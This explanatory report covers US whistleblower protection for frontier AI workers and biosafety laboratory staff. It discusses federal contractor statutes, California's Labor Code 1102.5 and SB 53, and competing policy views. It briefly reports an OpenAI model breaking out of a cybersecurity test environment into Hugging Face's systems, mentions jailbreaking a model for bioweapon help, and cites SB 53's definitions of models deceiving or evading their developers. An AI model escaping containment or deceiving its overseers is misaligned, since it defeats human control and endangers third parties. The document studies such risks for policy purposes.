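# Whistleblower protection in AI safety and biosecurity, and the limits it sets on support for people who report

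## How whistleblower protection works

A whistleblower protection law forbids employers from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The punishment, called retaliation, can be dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, a lawsuit or a less visible harm. Each law protects only reports that meet its conditions on what is reported, to whom and how. Reports that meet these conditions are called protected disclosures.

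Two groups of workers may see a danger to the public before any official does. The first is staff and contractors who build or test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The second is people who handle dangerous pathogens and people at synthetic DNA companies who check orders for parts of dangerous organisms.

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organization LawAI, gives an example for the first group. A company's tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that defeats the model's safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. For the second group, suppose a technician works in a university laboratory that studies a dangerous virus on a grant from the National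 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. She finds that the containment room's exhaust filter has failed its test twice, and the head of the laboratory keeps the experiments running. Nobody has been harmed in either case. The technician can probably point to a safety rule that the laboratory is breaking, but the AI company's employee may not find a rule that the company is breaking.

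### Employment at will and the public-policy exception

In almost every US state, employment is at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason. To challenge the dismissal, someone who loses a job after making a report must therefore find a law that forbids dismissing workers for reporting.

No general federal law protects whistleblowers who work for private employers, as LawAI explains. Congress has instead protected workers one industry or subject at a time, including railway staff who report breaches of rail safety law, employees in food processing, and anyone who files a workplace safety complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Aviation, nuclear power and mining also have their own statutes, but AI has no federal one. Some states protect private employees more broadly, and California's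 SB 53 specifically addresses frontier AI developers.

Where no statute applies, a dismissed worker may still be able to sue under the public-policy exception, which state judges created case by case. The exception covers dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. Forty-four states have some version of it, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025).

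A reporter can seldom tell in advance whether the exception will help, because a judge decides on the particular facts after the dismissal, and states differ over what makes a policy clear enough. LawAI gives a fairly generous account, in which whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety or law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues, who were arguing for a new federal law, describe a stricter practice, in which courts have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. That is a broad generalisation about forty-four bodies of case law. The tester's warning about biological weapons might well qualify under LawAI's account. Under the stricter practice she would lose because she has no statute to cite, while the technician could cite whatever rule governs the filter. Both accounts describe the exception as a remedy for dismissal, so it may not help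 a worker whose employer merely takes her off the project.

### Six questions that decide a claim

A statute makes the inquiry more orderly, though not always more certain. Nearly every claim turns on the same six questions:

1. Who made the report, and for whom did that person work?
2. What was the report about?
3. Who received it?
4. What did the reporter believe, and was the belief reasonable?
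5. What did the employer do, and was the report the reason?
6. What can a court or agency order?

An unfavorable answer to any one of them can defeat the claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) centers its advice to legislators on the first three and deliberately leaves enforcement aside. The last two matter as much to a person deciding whether to speak, because they determine how long she may wait and what she can recover.

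### The federal contractor and grantee statutes

Two federal statutes can protect both the tester and the technician, because coverage depends on who pays the employer, not its industry. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code (*Public Contracts*) protects people whose employers hold federal contracts or grants. Section 4701 of Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors and grantees. Congress passed the defence statute in 1986, started § 4712 as a four-year pilot in 2013, and made it permanent in 2016.

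**Who reported.** Both statutes protect an employee of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee or personal services contractor. The technician qualifies through the university's grant. NIH's *4.1.39 Whistleblower Protections*, part of the agency's grants policy, expressly applies § 4712 to employees of its grant recipients and subrecipients. The tester qualifies only if her employer has federal money. Bommasani and colleagues say more generally that public-sector protections may extend to private staff when the government buys AI from their company. The statutory wording does not require the employee to work on the funded project, so one federal contract could in principle bring a developer's whole workforce under § 4712. A freelance tester is in a weaker position, since both statutes refer to employees.

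Neither statute covers a disclosure by a contractor's employee that relates to an activity of an intelligence agency or is based on something the employee discovered while providing services to one. The statutes therefore would not cover the tester's report of a danger found while adapting a model for such an agency. They also create no new right to disclose classified information.

**What the report was about.** Both statutes list five kinds of subject matter, in slightly different words.

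| Subject | § 4712, federal contracts and grants | § 4701, Defense Department and NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanagement | "gross mismanagement of a Federal contract or grant" | Gross mismanagement of a Department or NASA contract or grant |
| Waste | "a gross waste of Federal funds" | Gross waste of Department or NASA funds |
| Abuse of authority | "an abuse of authority relating to a Federal contract or grant" | The same, for a Department or NASA contract or grant |
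| Danger | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Identical words, in a subparagraph of their own |
| Breach of law | "violation of law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract" or grant | The same, for a Department or NASA contract or grant |

The fourth row matters most to the tester because it covers reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law. It is less clear whether the danger must relate to the federal contract or grant. Read literally, § 4712 does not require this, because it links mismanagement, abuse of authority and breach of law to a "contract or grant", and waste to "Federal funds", but places no similar limit on danger.

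The defence statute is even clearer, and its amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Contractor employees* supports the literal reading. Until 2008 the statute protected only reports of a substantial violation of law related to a contract. That year Congress added reports of danger in the middle of one long sentence. In 2013 it split up the sentence and put reports of danger in their own subparagraph, which doesn't mention a contract.

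Official guides differ on whether all five kinds of disclosure must concern a federal grant or contract. The SBA, the federal agency for small businesses, describes § 4712 as protecting disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract", which implies that they must. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* repeats the statutory wording without that limit. The literal reading is the better one because an agency's summary cannot narrow a statute. But that reading appears untested, and a lawyer could not promise the tester that a judge would adopt it.

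The best-known ruling on such a link concerns breach of law. According to Justia's summary of *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services, et al* (2023), an intoxicated co-worker shoved a defence contractor's employee at a bar in the US embassy compound in Baghdad. She was reluctant to report it and did so only after the State Department and her employer asked her to. The employer then tried to transfer her, and fired her after she at first refused to go. According to FindLaw's copy of the appeal opinion, the trial court found no legal violation of the relevant kind and no connection between the shove and the defence contract. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal of her claim, so the statute did not protect her even though her employer had asked her to report. The case does not decide what happens when a report concerns danger, though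 an employer's lawyers would surely ask a court to extend the ruling to such reports.

"Substantial and specific" is a demanding standard. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees*, a guide from a firm that represents whistleblowers, says it requires the reporter to allege the nature of the harm, its likelihood and when it may occur. The technician can do this without much trouble by citing a named virus, a filter that failed two tests and experiments under way this week. The tester can describe the harm precisely, but its likelihood depends on whether a stranger misuses the model, and she can't say when it may occur. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the danger category promising for AI but raises the same difficulty, adding that experts disagree widely about the size of the risks.

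**Who received it.** Seven kinds of recipient count under § 4712:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the independent watchdog attached to a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing contracts or grants at the relevant agency
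- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the employer whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The defence list is nearly the same. Neither list includes journalists, campaign groups, the public, or a federal scientist who understands the danger but has no part in overseeing the contract. Inside the company, a tester who warns her own teammates may not have made a protected disclosure, whereas the same warning to a compliance officer would count. An hour of legal advice can make a great difference before someone sends the first email, but very little afterwards.

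An employee is protected only if she "reasonably believes" that the information she discloses is evidence of one of the five subjects. She keeps her protection even if she turns out to be mistaken, provided a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed the same. If a later inspection showed that the filter worked and the test equipment was faulty, the technician would still be protected.

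A whistleblower's belief must concern one of the subjects listed in the statute, so a sincere and reasonable belief that a model is somewhat risky does not satisfy a statute that requires a substantial and specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal to loosen this requirement by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

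Courts also apply belief tests under related laws, and the choice of statute can decide the outcome for the same set of facts. Bloomberg Law's *Honeywell Stops Engineer's Bid to Revive Retaliation Lawsuit* (2025) reports that an engineer who had raised alleged fraud under a Navy contract lost her case. She sued under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Under that law, courts consider both what the employee believed in good faith and what a reasonable employee would have believed. In a case against the defence contractor SAIC, a court threw out an employee's False Claims Act claim but sent his claim under the defence contractor statute to trial, according to the opinion on Law.co.

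The statutes prohibit an employer from discharging, demoting or "otherwise" discriminating against an employee as a reprisal, their term for retaliation. The word "otherwise" can cover subtler penalties than dismissal. A reprisal is prohibited even if a federal official asked for it, unless the official had authority to order it and left the employer no choice.

Motive is usually the contested part, since employers rarely admit that they retaliated. Both statutes use the burdens of proof in section 1221(e) of title 5, which governs claims by federal civil servants. The employee must show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This rule favours the employee, but it applies only if the statute covers her report.

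**What an agency or court can order.** Suppose the university dismisses the technician. She has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the grant. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, alleges no violation of the statute or repeats a matter that another proceeding she started has already addressed. A report is due within 180 days, which the inspector general can extend by up to 180 more if she agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to deny relief or to act on the complaint. An order can require the university to:

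- stop the reprisal
- give her the job back, with back pay and other compensatory damages
- pay the costs she reasonably incurred in bringing the complaint, including lawyers' fees

If the agency head denies relief or issues no order within 210 days, the complainant may sue in federal district court, which hears the case afresh, with a jury if either side requests one. A full extension can lengthen the wait to 390 days. Once she is able to sue, she has two years to do so. An unfavourable finding by the inspector general is admissible as evidence in court. The procedure under § 4701 is nearly identical, except that since 2024 the agency head must also notify the complainant of the decision in writing.

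An employee cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract. How far confidentiality agreements still deter people is another matter.

### Protection, immunity and reward

Protection from retaliation limits what an employer may do to a worker. Immunity protects a person from liability for disclosing information, and a reward pays them for supplying it. Most whistleblower laws do not provide all three, although people often assume they do.

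The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides the main federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a model's test results might qualify. According to LawAI, the Act shields a person from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The Act and § 4712 do not always protect the same disclosures. If the tester reports a danger that breaks no law, § 4712 may protect her job, but the trade-secret immunity does not apply. If she shows the test results to her own lawyer because she suspects a crime, she has the immunity, but § 4712 does not protect the disclosure because a private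 lawyer is not among the seven recipients.

Rewards for reporting are rarer and mostly cover financial misconduct. Wilson and colleagues compare two laws in this area. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities violations and certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the federal regulators of securities and commodity futures, and also offers them payment for original information that leads to successful enforcement. A tester could use either law only if she could tie her safety concern to financial misconduct, for example by showing that the company had misled investors about its safeguards.

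Neither § 4712 nor § 4701 offers a reward. The technician can recover lawyers' fees only after winning her case, so she, her lawyer or an outside fund has to cover the cost until then.

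## Four views of the gap in protection

A tester who warns the government about biological weapons may have strong protection in California but very little in another state. A colleague who reports a different danger may have little in either. People who work on these laws disagree about how many workers lack protection and what would help them. Some want Congress to pass a law specifically for AI. Some reply that existing law covers more workers than campaigners suggest, and some worry that broad protection would expose secrets. Others think that protection from retaliation does little unless somebody also rewards, advises and listens to the people who report.

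These views overlap. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, argues for both a federal law and better-equipped agencies. LawAI's researchers emphasise existing Californian law and take trade secrets seriously, but they also support the federal bill.

### The case for a dedicated federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In a statement that the Office of Senator Coons (2025) published that June, Grassley said that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up". In its press release *ICYMI*, Grassley's office puts part of the blame on some AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, which it says discourage staff from going to the federal government, including Congress.

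The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, called the bill critical in *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The group compares AI with older dangerous industries, arguing that nuclear and airline workers have whistleblower protections written for their industries while AI workers do not. Whistleblower Network News reports this argument in *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*.

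AIWI mainly argues that many of the gravest risks are not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) illustrate this with a recent incident in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body. Breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime, but running a risky test may not be, and the employee's warning would have been about the test.

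*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that existing statutes fit the AI industry badly in other ways. Safety researchers report problems as part of their ordinary work, so an employer can argue that they were only doing their jobs and made no protected disclosure. Many staff need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Much of their pay is company equity, which whistleblower statutes rarely mention. According to self-reported figures, median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity.

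Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe researchers at independent evaluation organisations who test a developer's model before release under an unpaid partnership. Such a researcher might discover that the developer had reported only its favourable results. She has no employment relationship with the developer, so a law that covers only a company's employees and contractors would probably not protect her.

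Campaigners also want Congress to act before a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron and that the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that legislators already know how AI companies discourage people from speaking and need not wait for a catastrophe.

Figures from other fields are good evidence that insiders know things auditors miss. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, credits whistleblowers with nearly $53 billion, or about 70 per cent, of the money that the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. Ganz and Koch cite research that attributes 40 per cent of fraud detection in other industries to whistleblowers and 16.5 per cent to internal audits. But fraud is already illegal, and the government often pays people to report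 it, so these figures are weaker evidence that protection from Congress would lead AI staff to report dangers that break no law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has not satisfied these campaigners. It protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this "too high a standard to meet". Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg of the law firm Katz Banks Kumin object that the public faces many smaller harms, such as biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. But in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), they call the law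 the strongest of any state's.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. In remarks that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto published, he said that employees now have to choose between staying silent and quitting to go public, and he called for the law to provide a way to "keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators".

### How much existing law already covers

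The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects to accounts that leave out the law already in force. In March 2025, a working group appointed by California's governor was taking comments on a draft report on frontier AI. LawAI's response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), pointed out that the group's overview of whistleblower law omitted California's own statute.

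That statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, because most people who work on frontier models are in California. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, and she is covered whether or not her employer receives federal money.

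The statute also covers more whenever legislators regulate AI, because employees can report breaches of each new duty placed on a company. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee, even one with no safety role, may now report a breach of those duties, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If the tester worked for such a developer and it published a false account of her results, she could report it as a violation of law.

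Some campaign language, however, overstates the gap. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto writes that OpenAI whistleblowers have "no explicit legal federal protections whatsoever", which is fair if it means protections written for AI. But OpenAI whistleblowers took a complaint about the company's contracts to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the law firm itself says that AI employees can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act.

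For laboratories, the argument rests on § 4712, the federal contractor and grantee statute that covers the technician through her university's grant. Gitau and colleagues, who campaign for the federal AI bill, present it as a model for protecting outside evaluators of AI systems. But the statute's wording alone does not show how many laboratory workers it covers, and it does not cover laboratories funded entirely with private money.

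LawAI nevertheless wants new legislation. Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and LawAI considers this the section's most important gap. Some AI staff work in other states, and nobody knows where future developers will set up. LawAI also expects a new law to encourage people whom existing law already covers, since many may not know about the existing law or may doubt that it applies to them.

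*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) endorses Grassley's bill on LawAI's behalf. It compares AI with the music-sharing service Napster, which appeared in 1999 before anyone knew whether its methods were legal. By the time courts had decided, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005. An employee who sees a danger in a new model may face the same uncertainty and cannot wait six years for an answer.

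### Secrecy and the burden on industry

LawAI also sets out the strongest reasons for keeping protection narrow. A law that covered every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. An employee who published details of a model's dangerous abilities might also endanger the public by helping hostile governments or criminals reproduce them. LawAI is writing about AI, but the concern applies equally to a laboratory worker who publishes the method behind a dangerous experiment.

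Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, would protect reports made to the government or within the company, but not reports to the press. In a 2025 Lawfare podcast episode, *A Right to Warn*, he said companies understandably don't want their trade secrets on the front page of a newspaper, where competitors could read them.

AI companies raised similar concerns while California was drafting SB 53. Sunny Gandhi is vice president of political affairs at Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. In late 2025 he told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies "want to make sure that their trade secrets are protected" (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). He also thought that more people would use the protection unfairly if too many qualified for it.

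Early drafts of the bill covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In September 2025 legislators narrowed the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the San Francisco Public Press, opponents had written to legislative committees objecting strongly to the earlier wording. Staff for State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, but would not say who asked for the changes. The link between the narrower wording and trade secrets therefore depends largely on Gandhi's account.

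A related worry is that legislators will burden a young industry too early. In 2024, 165 industry-side opponents warned of regulatory overreach in SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed. The bill included broad whistleblower protection but also many other provisions, so their opposition is poor evidence of what the industry thinks about whistleblowers.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Bullock for Lawfare, raised a more specific objection. Companies that fear whistleblowers might hire fewer people, screen recruits for loyalty or share information with fewer staff. Fewer employees would then learn of a danger, so a protective law could reduce the number of reports. Bullock accepted that this could happen in theory but doubted that AI companies were worried enough to do it. He had seen nobody oppose Grassley's bill. Bullock and Arnold add that Martin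 Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, whom they describe as libertarian-minded, reacted favourably to bills such as SB 53.

Gandhi, Bullock and Arnold all support some protection for whistleblowers, so they are arguing for a narrow law rather than no law. Whistleblowing can also help a company keep its secrets. The U.S. Senate's text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity or anyone else steal AI technology.

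### Rewards, a competent office and independent advice

Even under a generous law against retaliation, a person who reports is worse off than if she had stayed silent, at least until she wins her case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) therefore proposes a central office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, pay for useful ones and advise people considering one. Its recommendations are based partly on well-known cases, and in most of those the whistleblower suffered retaliation.

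Beri and Baker model their rewards on those of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty that results from their information. They suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large. They rely on economic work by Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain and with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose. Both are likely to be high in AI, where a lead over competitors is worth a great deal and an employee may give up an unusually lucrative career. The reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

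Beri and Baker also answer two objections to rewards. The first is that rewards may attract false reports, but they think these do little damage if the office rarely acts on them. The second is that rewards might weaken people's moral reasons for coming forward. They concede that the experimental evidence on this conflicts, but still judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

Basing rewards on penalties is a serious limitation for AI, because a company that has broken no law pays no penalty for the employee to share. Grassley's bill includes no rewards, and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto explain that Congress typically offers them only after it has set standards for an industry. An article in the National Law Review argues that complaints should be "welcomed and rewarded" under the law, but rewards for reporting lawful dangers would need a source of money other than penalties.

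The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift such tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips per person a year.

Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act as important as protection itself. They want any agency that receives reports about AI to have access to technical experts and deadlines for its replies. The European Union's whistleblowing directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue that without deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to assume that nothing will happen, and call this belief the main deterrent to reporting.

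Their concern applies in California, where an employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change anything. Rozenshtein had a similar doubt about the federal bill, because the government may learn of a danger and do nothing. Bullock largely agreed about the present government but replied that officials must learn about AI risks before they can regulate them well.

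Finally, Beri and Baker propose an independent advice body. Many people who discover wrongdoing are under severe stress when they decide what to do, and breaches of AI rules may be hard to recognise. An advice body could help an employee judge whether she has reasonable cause for her belief before she risks her job by reporting.

### Where the views part

- **Dangers that break no law.** Everyone quoted above accepts that some lawful dangers fall outside existing protection. They differ over how many, and even over what individual states' laws provide. Bullock described New York's protections as "pretty light" in 2025, while Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations.
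- **Laboratory workers.** On paper, a technician on a federal grant has better protection than many AI employees. That advantage depends on how many laboratories have such funding and on whether inspectors general and courts apply the statute as generously as it reads.
- **Secrecy.** The main disagreement is over who may receive a report, and it divides even AIWI's own publications. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues recommended protecting disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advised against public disclosure in the same month because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Koch is an author of both papers.
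- **Protection in practice.** A good statute may still fail the people who rely on it. Gitau and colleagues recall a complaint by Grassley and another senator, Patrick Leahy, that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* raises a simpler problem, which is that the best protection is worthless to employees who have never heard of it.
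- **What helpers can do.** Kokotajlo said that he and his wife badly wanted to know whether they were "legally in the clear". Where the law is unsettled, a lawyer may be able to offer only an estimate. It is an open question how far technical advice, money or an official advice body can make up for that.
- **What a new law would add.** LawAI expects a federal statute to give potential whistleblowers more certainty. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but warn that one of its phrases, about a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, could take years of litigation to interpret.

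## Are AI workers protected when a danger breaks no law?

Suppose the AI company broke no law by releasing the model that the tester had found could give expert help with a biological weapon. If she works in New York or Illinois, the state's general whistleblower statute probably protects her. If she works in California, her protection depends on her job, how much computing power her employer has used to train a model, and how many people the weapon could harm. Elsewhere, she may have only the public-policy exception, unless her employer also misled investors or holds a federal contract.

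### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects only employees who report violations of law, but it protects them well. The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). A Californian employer therefore cannot use the defence that worries Ganz and Koch, that a safety researcher who reports a problem is only doing her job. The statute also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it suspects she has reported or may report, because she refused to take part in a violation, or because a relative made a report. The rule about relatives matters around San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI.

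None of this helps the tester if she has no law to point to. The statute protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a release broke a rule, but it is hard to hold that belief reasonably without some rule in mind.

Freelancers also fall outside the statute. The Institute for Law & AI considers this an important limit because frontier companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A tester employed by a staffing agency and placed with an AI company may still have a claim against that company, because the statute's definition of an employer includes a "client employer", California's term for a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor. A freelancer who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but one with several clients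 would probably fail. The Institute also reads the Labor Code as governing only employment contracts under California law, so the statute may not cover a tester who works remotely from another state if that state's law governs her contract.

An employee who qualifies has a good chance of proving her case. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must use the framework in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, according to Seyfarth's employment law guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2025). That framework divides the burden of proof in the employee's favour, as the federal contractor statutes do. She can recover damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and a 2020 change in the law lets the court make the employer pay her lawyer.

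Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from enforcing rules that protect trade secrets, which is a problem for a tester whose evidence is confidential test results.

### What SB 53 adds

Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the employer, the employee and the danger each meet a definition.

The employer must be a frontier developer, which is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI also had annual revenue above $500 million, which makes a frontier developer "large" and gives it extra duties. The count is probably too low by now, because the threshold is fixed and developers keep training larger models. Companies also seldom disclose how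 much computing power they use, so others may have passed the threshold without the public knowing. An outside lawyer may be unable to find out whether an employer qualifies before her client has to decide whether to report.

The employee must be a covered employee, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the definitions on FindLaw, a critical safety incident can be any of the following:

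- harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death, injury or damage to property
- a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The tester assesses whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so she fits the definition about as well as anyone could. It is less clear whether her colleagues do. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, since they guard against theft of the model's weights, while a narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who keeps the servers running and happens to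 see the test results in a shared document is unlikely to qualify under either reading.

The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". Besides setting the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, SB 53 requires the risk to be foreseeable and material. All the harm must also come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

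- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The tester's finding belongs under the first item, but the company's lawyers could argue that the help fell short of expert level, or that an attacker would be unlikely to hurt more than 50 people. They could also rely on an exclusion for information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without a model. She would be in a much better position if her tests had compared the model's help with what a person could learn from a search engine and a library.

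Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and a risk of hundreds of deaths may not either if they would happen at different times and in different ways. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count at any scale. While the bill was pending, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. Legislators later lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but did not add explosives to the list.

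The tester must also choose the right person to tell. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, permits disclosure to the state's Attorney General (who has a whistleblower hotline), a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there. Inside the company, her own manager is the safest choice. A compliance lawyer might not count, because he has no authority over her and may not be responsible for critical safety incidents.

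Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The company has to send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Anonymity will offer little protection if only three people ran the tests. The Institute for Law & AI also identified a mismatch in the wording. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone whose belief is sincere but unreasonable could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her.

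If the company retaliates, the burden of proof works as it does under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 also lets a court order the company to stop retaliating while the case is pending, for example by giving the tester her job back. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For someone whose equity has not vested, or whose visa depends on her job, a quick order may be worth more than damages several years later.

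The Institute for Law & AI calls the $10,000 penalty "meagre" beside the $1 million that a company can owe for other breaches of SB 53. It is slightly less than a week's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic, according to figures cited by Ganz and Koch. The tester may not be able to get even that sum, because the penalty appears in section 1102.5 and applies to violations of "this section", and section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own. The Institute acknowledges that a lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat to a company. Section 1107.1 also has no rule about relatives, so the protection for a reporter's spouse may depend on whether the report concerned a violation or only a danger.

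### When a company's own promises create a violation

The server engineer can also report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, as any employee can. Whether a company has breached SB 53 sometimes depends on what it has promised.

Suppose a large frontier developer commits in its published safety framework to withhold any model that gives expert help with biological weapons until it has added certain safeguards. If the company releases the model without them, it violates state law, and the engineer can report the violation to any government agency or to her manager. She does not need to show how many people might die. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before the release, so leaving out the tester's result may be a separate violation.

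Companies can avoid much of this by writing their frameworks cautiously, because a promise only to "consider" safeguards is hard to break. A company can also change its framework if it publishes a justification. The engineer's protection therefore depends partly on a document that her employer wrote and can revise, so she should read the current version before she reports anything.

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents would not help her at this stage. Developers must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone normally doesn't count as an incident, unless it deceives its developer, in which case increased risk is enough. The Institute for Law & AI therefore criticises SB 53 for doing more to get incidents recorded than to protect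 people who warn that one is coming.

### New York and Illinois

The text of the statutes shows that New York's protection is broader than Bullock suggested, but New York is not the only exception. Illinois has protected reports of danger in similar words since January 2025.

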